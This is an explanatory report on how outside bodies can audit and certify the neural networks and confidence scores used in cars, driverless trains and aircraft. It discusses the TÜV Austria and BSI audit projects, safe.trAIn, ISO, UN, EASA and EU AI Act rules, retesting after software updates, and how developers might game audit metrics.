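The people who build a network usually also choose the test crops, the threshold and the measure they report. Each choice can make a score look better than it is, even if everyone involved is honest.

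Unseen data removes the most serious of these problems. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria and its research partners, describes a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, so images of the same patient appeared in both the training set and the test set, and the network learned to use features of individual patients. When a later version of the study kept the patients apart, the results got worse. The same thing can happen with driving data if frames of one pedestrian are in both sets. An outside body that records its own crops on other streets avoids this without having to trust how the developer split the data.

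The outside body also fixes the criteria before it sees any results. Otherwise a developer whose score fails on selective risk could report its calibration error instead, which can be zero even for a constant score that can't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The threshold also has to stay fixed. If the developer lowers it because the test showed too many false alarms, the test crops have become tuning data, and someone has to measure the error rate again on new crops.

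Published confidence intervals let readers judge how much a result could be due to luck. A test with no errors in 300 crops and one with no errors in 30,000 both have an observed error rate of zero, but the upper limits on their true error rates are about 1% and 0.01% at 95% confidence.

### The procedure in order

Suppose an outside body examines the illustrative network. Its developer claims that the car accepts at least 80% of crops and that at most 1% of the accepted labels are wrong. All numbers in this example are invented.

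1. The developer writes the claim down in a form that a test could refute, including the threshold and the response to a rejected label.

2. Both sides agree on the domain, meaning the streets, weather, light and camera settings that the claim covers, and on how to draw crops from it.

3. They set the pass marks, based on the hazard analysis, and choose the statistical test.

4. The developer hands over the network, the score and the threshold in one fixed version. The auditor records a checksum, a number that changes if anyone alters the files.

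5. The auditor collects and labels the crops. The developer doesn't see them.

6. The auditor runs the test once, on the same kind of computer as in the car. A desktop machine could give a different result, since rounding to fewer digits can ruin a softmax score without affecting the labels.

7. The auditor publishes every agreed result with its interval, including the failures, and gives the plain softmax score's results on the same crops for comparison.

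8. The report lists the changes that would end its validity, such as new software, a different camera or another city.

The second step is harder than it looks. Schweighofer and colleagues want the definition of the domain to cover how the inputs arise in practice, the technical conditions for recording them, and the sampling plan. To show why the sampling plan matters, they describe a factory that makes 80% blue parts and 20% red ones. If an inspector picks parts at random, a system that gets every blue part right and every red one wrong can still reach 80% accuracy. If the inspector picks equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right.

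Street crops have the same problem. Suppose 3% of crops show pedestrians, and the network is right on 90% of those and on 98.25% of everything else. Its accuracy is 98% on a random sample, but about 96% if the auditor takes equal numbers from the four classes. An auditor will usually need both figures, because the random sample gives the error rate in normal driving and the balanced one contains enough pedestrians to estimate the network's accuracy on them.

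A domain described in words also leaves room for dispute. If the domain is "daylight", one side may count the half hour after sunset and the other may not. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest going by what an average informed user would understand, a standard borrowed from product liability law. That settles most images, but networks often fail on the borderline ones. It would be safer for both sides to agree before the test which of a set of borderline images fall inside the domain, and to attach those decisions and images to the agreement.

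For the third step, Schweighofer and colleagues use a binomial test, which calculates how likely an inadequate system would be to do at least as well by luck. The system passes if this probability is below the usual limit of 5%. Suppose the required accuracy is 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right doesn't pass, because a system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, passes because the probability is only 3.2%.

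The illustrative network fails by this standard. It made 80 errors in 8,000 accepted labels, exactly 1%, but the auditor could conclude that the true rate is below 1% only if there were no more than about 65 errors. A developer therefore needs a margin below 1%. A score with a true selective risk of 0.7% would pass about nine times in ten, while one with 0.8% would pass only slightly more than half the time.

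Audits usually involve several limits, such as separate ones for rain and for pedestrians. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend controlling the chance of at least one false pass across all the tests. The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This is stricter than necessary if the system has to pass every test, because a system that breaks one limit would still have to pass that test by chance. The correction matters when the developer gets several attempts or can advertise each passed test separately.

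### Validating a score and certifying a product

Certification determines whether one version of a product meets a list of requirements. Validating a confidence score means testing whether low scores predict failures, and a product can be certified without anyone having tried this. For example, an inspector might confirm that a car displays a confidence value between 0 and 1, but a car that always displays 0.98 would pass this check too.

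Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also warns in its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* that an audit report does not by itself show that robustness or reliability is adequate for a particular application, so users have to assess the risk themselves.

There is no reference value for the uncertainty of an image, so an auditor has to judge a score by how well it performs a task. Schweighofer and colleagues list three tasks: choosing which outputs to accept, separating right outputs from wrong ones, and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A score can do well on one task and badly on another. GRAM, for example, detected novel images but was no better than chance at finding ordinary errors. The auditor therefore has to test the score on the task the vehicle uses it for. If the planner multiplies the score by the harm a collision would cause, the auditor also has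 to check calibration.

Krumpl and colleagues found that the results of out-of-distribution scores depended heavily on how developers had trained the network, so a test of a score on one network is weak evidence of how well it will work on another. To validate the method itself, an outside body would have to try it on many networks, with different designs and training, and publish how often it beat softmax. Testing the score on one car's network is enough to validate it for that car, but the result doesn't apply to a competitor's car that uses the same formula.

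### An audit of traffic-sign recognition

A German project tried out part of such an audit. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) describes how BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT drew up 50 requirements for neural networks in vehicles. They started from existing safety and security standards and added what was missing. The requirements cover performance, robustness, explanations, external monitoring and documentation. Each requirement has a rating for each of four risk levels taken from ISO 26262, so an auditor can select those that suit a given system.

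The team compared ten possible applications for a practical trial. They judged one of these, detecting road users, complex to audit. They chose a traffic-sign assistant, which needs less computing and has plenty of public data, and which they rated low in safety relevance. They then trained a network themselves on 43 classes of German signs and tested it against three of the 50 requirements.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
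|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable performance in the worst case | More than 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain | About 79% | Fail |
| Acceptable performance in the worst case | More than 90% accuracy under a digital attack | About 21% | Fail |
| Independent training, test and evaluation data | Review of documents, code and data | Three separate sets | Pass |
| Explained decisions | Heat maps for 60 images per class | Network relied mostly on the centre of the image | Pass |

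The accuracy of 79% in simulated rain is well short of 90%. With 2,580 images, chance would account for an error of only about 1.6 percentage points if the images were independent. But Alagarswamy and colleagues stress that the 90% and the strength of the rain were only examples. In a real audit, experts would have to justify both.

The attack result depends even more on the settings. The attack could change the image by up to 0.3. If that limit applies to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, each value could change by about 76 brightness steps, nearly ten times the 8 steps that Schweighofer and colleagues describe as common in research. Alagarswamy and colleagues also note that the attack altered digital files, whereas stickers or paint on a real sign are the greater threat.

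The later Austrian white paper gives reasons to doubt two of the shortcuts. It lists as common mistakes simulating operating conditions with filters instead of recording them, and trusting a network too much because a heat map shows that it used the centre of the object. Schweighofer and colleagues use heat maps only to find faults, such as reliance on a watermark. They know of no current method that can confirm that a network uses the right features. By that standard, the pass for explained decisions means that the team found no obvious fault.

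None of the three requirements tests a confidence score, and a score could have changed what the rain result means in practice. At 79% accuracy, about 540 of the 2,580 labels were wrong. If a good score had led the assistant to reject 500 of those along with 300 correct ones, it would have shown the driver 1,780 signs, about 40 of them (2%) wrong. An assistant that shows no sign when the score is low might be acceptable in heavy rain, even though its network fails. With a bad score, the same network would show wrong speed limits. The audit covered only the labels, so it can't distinguish these cases.

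The test was also less independent than a real one, because the same people wrote the requirements and trained the network. That was reasonable for a first trial of the method. The team wanted to test industrial systems and real hardware next.

ZF carried out a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, for BSI, again with TÜViT. It was to turn the requirements into concrete test criteria by September 2024, according to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the results of the original project as a first step towards a technical guideline. In January 2025, BSI sent such a guideline to a UN working party on automated vehicles. It probably grew out of these projects, though the record of BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) doesn't state the connection. As its title indicates,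 the guideline concerns security, which covers attacks more directly than ordinary errors in fog.

### The Austrian audit catalogue

TÜV Austria began work on its catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019 and has since used it to audit several AI systems in operation. The catalogue covers secure software, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part, which is the one relevant to a confidence score, requires a statistical definition of the domain, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

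The developer should set the minimum requirements before or early in development, based on the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. A developer who sets them at the end already knows what the network can do and may be tempted to require no more than that.

The catalogue treats out-of-distribution detection as part of robustness. The developer has to list the unfamiliar situations that the detector should recognise and describe each one as carefully as the normal domain. Someone then collects separate examples of every situation. The developer chooses the threshold on validation data and measures detection on test data that wasn't used to choose it. The auditor also checks what the system does after an alarm.

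Listing the situations is a sensible response to the limits that Fang and colleagues proved. If the list for the example car contained loose cargo, animals and thick smoke, the test would give a detection rate for each, but no assurance about an unlisted obstacle such as a fallen tree.

The white paper's formal definition is less convincing. It calls an input out-of-distribution if its probability under the normal domain is below some small limit. Li and colleagues showed with their two bell curves that a low probability isn't the same as a high chance of novelty. A rare but legitimate input, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume, could fall below the limit, while an unknown object that resembles a common one might not. The definition does little harm in the audit, because the auditor tests on the listed situations.

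The catalogue has requirements for how developers choose, evaluate and use a method for scoring uncertainty, such as having a fallback when uncertainty is high. The white paper also lists mistakes that TÜV Austria's auditors have come across. Some developers never test the checks on incoming data separately from the rest of the system. Others keep no record of when the fallback starts, so they can't trace errors afterwards. Some show users a heat map to indicate how far to trust an output, when they should show an uncertainty estimate.

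The catalogue covers machine learning in general, and the white paper's main worked example is about scratches on painted metal, so a car maker would still have to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable and how to sample them. Some of the people who wrote the white paper also develop and sell these audits, so its case for the audits is not neutral.

### A trial safety case for a driverless train

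Assessors have come closer to a full review in rail. In the German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, Siemens and 15 partners designed obstacle detection for a driverless regional train and wrote a trial safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The partners included three separate inspection companies, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (Röhrig, 2025) is TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic's account of the project.

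The review started late because test data were missing, and the project needed an extra three months. In a summary of the report, Röhrig and Walter state that the detector performed too poorly in tests for its intended use. The safety case relied heavily on tests, which can only partly represent the conditions of such a complex system. Some of the tools for testing the network had not been adequately checked.

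*Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, by another inspection company, TÜV NORD Systems, adds that the detector didn't meet the functional requirements, particularly the 600-metre range. TÜV NORD considers the approach suitable in principle but wants much better proof that the safety measures are as effective as the developers claim. A confidence monitor is one such measure. If a safety case relies on the monitor to catch nine errors in ten, an assessor needs a test showing that it does.

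TÜV NORD Systems also found that assessing a machine-learning system involves less checking against rules and more individual expert judgement than usual, so the result depends more on who does the assessment. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the evidence for a monitor is good enough, and a developer could look for the more lenient one. Fixed numerical criteria would reduce this problem.

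All the assessors in safe.trAIn were project partners. They still reported that the system wasn't good enough, which counts in their favour, though they faced no pressure from an operator waiting to put the train into service.

### No validated confidence score among these results

None of the results above validates a per-output confidence score for a vehicle. The German traffic-sign audit tested accuracy, explanations and the separation of data. TÜV Austria's white paper sets out a method for judging such a score but does not report a test on a car. The summaries of safe.trAIn cover the detector and its safety case.

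Two other projects addressed related questions. PRISSMA, a French research project, worked on how to evaluate and certify automated road vehicles that contain AI components. MLEAP was a study for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It examined whether training data are complete and representative, how well networks generalise, and how robust they are. These properties affect how often a network is wrong, but they don't establish whether a low confidence score identifies the wrong outputs.

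A vehicle operator who wants an independently validated score would therefore have to commission a test for the particular network and routes, using the procedure above or a similar one, rather than pick a score from these projects.

### Standards for road vehicles

Alagarswamy and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262 and the UN's cybersecurity rules for vehicles were written for conventional software. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, fills part of this gap. According to a German textbook published by dpunkt, it and the more general report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deal with data quality, explainable behaviour and the monitoring of AI components in operation. This gives developers a reason to include a runtime monitor, but they still have to choose the confidence score and the pass mark, and show that both suit the hazard.

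UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. It doesn't set numerical pass marks for performance. A developer who relies on a confidence score would have to argue that it works, and the assessor would judge the argument.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series concerns the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, according to Alagarswamy and colleagues, gives background on existing assessment methods, and a later part covers formal methods, which prove limits mathematically. The series is closest to the margins and certificates discussed earlier and has the same weakness, since a label can be stable and still be wrong.

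The UN's work covers the whole vehicle. Its regulation on automated driving systems relies on the manufacturer's safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, vehicle tests and monitoring in service. In June 2024, the UNECE forum that writes UN vehicle regulations adopted separate guidance on AI in vehicles, which recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment. A confidence score could support the safety case, but an inspector can't assess the score by watching the car brake for a dummy pedestrian.

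### Rail and aviation

The railway software standard EN 50716 is the strictest of these documents. Röhrig reports that it marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for software at all four safety integrity levels, which express how reliably a function has to work. The standard's stated reason is that there is no generally accepted way yet to verify and validate such software.

A railway company can still use a network, but it has to justify the departure from the standard in detail. Röhrig adds that the company must prove separately that its safety measures are effective enough for the required level, because no ready-made package of measures exists. The rules for the train as a whole still apply. A confidence monitor could be one of the safety measures, and it would need its own evidence.

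Aviation guidance addresses confidence most directly. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain. It also asks for an indication of how reliable an output is, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. EASA doesn't prescribe a particular score, and many of those covered so far could meet this requirement.

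EASA followed this in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have worked on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard was still a draft in 2025.

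### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are two ways to achieve robustness. The article doesn't require a confidence score for each output, although a fail-safe plan needs some signal to trigger it.

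The article also doesn't apply directly to most of the systems covered here. The Act applies to vehicles, trains and aircraft by amending the laws that already govern them, including the type-approval regulation for cars (2018/858), the railway interoperability directive (2016/797) and the aviation safety regulation (2018/1139). When the EU writes new technical rules under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) therefore expected rules specific to the car industry to follow.

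*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Car makers still depend on the separate vehicle rules, whose content will matter more to them than either date.

TÜV companies, which sell tests, and car makers, which pay for them, are trying to influence those rules. TÜV Rheinland's *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for neutral testing by outside technical services to continue. The VDA, which represents the German car industry, wants the Act applied in a proportionate and practical way, and welcomes the European Commission's position that not every AI system in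 a regulated product is automatically high-risk. The classification matters for confidence scores because a lower one could mean that no outsider examines the monitor.

### Who supplies the test data

Auditors rarely have a fleet of cars with the right camera in the right position, so the developer supplies many of the recordings. The delay in safe.trAIn shows how a review can stall without them. Relying on the developer's recordings weakens the main benefit of an independent review, because the developer can influence the result without falsifying anything. For example, if cars upload only the scenes that their own software flags as interesting, the recordings will leave out the pedestrians that the software missed with high confidence.

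Auditors can reduce this dependence by picking hours of driving at random, asking for the complete recordings and labeling them without the network's help. They can also mount their own recorder in a few of the developer's cars. Public collections are cheaper, but the network may have trained on them, and their cameras often differ from the car's. A small sample recorded by the auditor is still useful, because a large gap between the results on that sample and those on the developer's data would be a warning.

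Another complication is that the developer usually pays for the audit. Publishing the criteria and all the results makes it harder for either side to gain from a lenient test.

### When an update outdates the certificate

Schweighofer and colleagues state that modifying a certified model invalidates the guarantees from its statistical tests. Retraining can also cause a network to lose abilities it had before. For example, extra training on snow might make it worse at recognising cyclists in summer. The UN guidance on AI in vehicles recommends that software updates not significantly change certified functions unless the manufacturer renews the certification.

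Repeating the test after every update gives the developer many attempts to pass. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tests are independent, at least one of ten such versions will pass about 40% of the time.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to control this. In fixed-sequence testing, the auditor tests the versions in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. An inadequate version can then get through only if it passes its own test by luck, and the auditor tests it only once. But one failure blocks all later versions, even good ones. The fallback procedure avoids this by dividing the 5% among the versions. With two versions and equal shares, the auditor tests version one at 2.5%. If it passes, its 2.5% is added to version two's, and the auditor tests version two at 5%. If it fails, the auditor tests version two at 2.5%.

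Both methods assume that the developer doesn't learn the answers. If the auditor returns the crops that the network got wrong, the developer can train on them, and adjusting the percentages won't make the test valid again. Using fresh crops for each major version is safer but costs more. An auditor could reuse crops for minor updates if the developer learns only whether the version passed.

The surroundings can change as well, even if the software doesn't. Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much this can matter:

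change in error ≤ distance between the old and new conditions

The distance is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. If 95% of the crops on a new route come from the same source as before and 5% are of an entirely new kind, the distance is 0.05. The error rate can then rise by at most five percentage points, from 2% to 7% in the illustrative network. This limit holds if the correct label for any image stays the same.

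The limit is hard to use for real images. Two collections of photographs share almost no identical images, so estimating the distance between them requires a model of their features, and that model can fail to capture the difference that matters. The white paper therefore recommends watching the inputs for a shift, then checking a labelled sample to see whether the shift does any harm.

Some organisations are trying to replace the single certificate with continuous assessment. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes CABCA, a specification under which the developer or a third party measures criteria throughout a system's life. The consultancy usd's *A5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 BSI published a draft of its own general framework for auditing AI. For a confidence score, continuous assessment could mean labelling a few hundred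 random crops from the fleet each week. The auditor would see a gradual drift in calibration, but would need far longer to notice a change in rare failures.

### When the measure becomes the target

When a measure determines whether a product can go on sale, developers have a reason to improve the measured number by any available means, even if the confidence scores become no more useful. Calibration error is easy to reduce in this way. A developer could shift every confidence score towards the average accuracy, which would make right and wrong labels harder to tell apart.

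Lists of test situations can encourage the same behaviour. If developers know that the auditor will test loose cargo, animals and smoke, they can train the detector on those. The detection rate on the list would rise, perhaps to nearly 100%, and would no longer indicate how well the detector works on anything else. Training on known hazards is worthwhile, so the auditor shouldn't discourage it. But the auditor could keep some situations secret and replace them after each round, which would give a separate detection rate for objects the developer hadn't prepared for.

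Requiring several measures at once makes manipulation harder. A developer who shifts all scores towards the average would pass on calibration but fail on selective risk, because the threshold could no longer separate good labels from bad ones.

The most direct check is to compare the test result with the monitor's performance on the road. Suppose an audit found that the monitor catches 60% of wrong labels on pedestrians. After a year, the auditor could label a random sample of recordings from the fleet, find the network's wrong labels and count how many the monitor rejected. If the share were 30%, either the roads or the software would have changed, or the test would have measured the wrong thing. The sample has to be random because a sample of only flagged recordings would leave out the errors the monitor missed.
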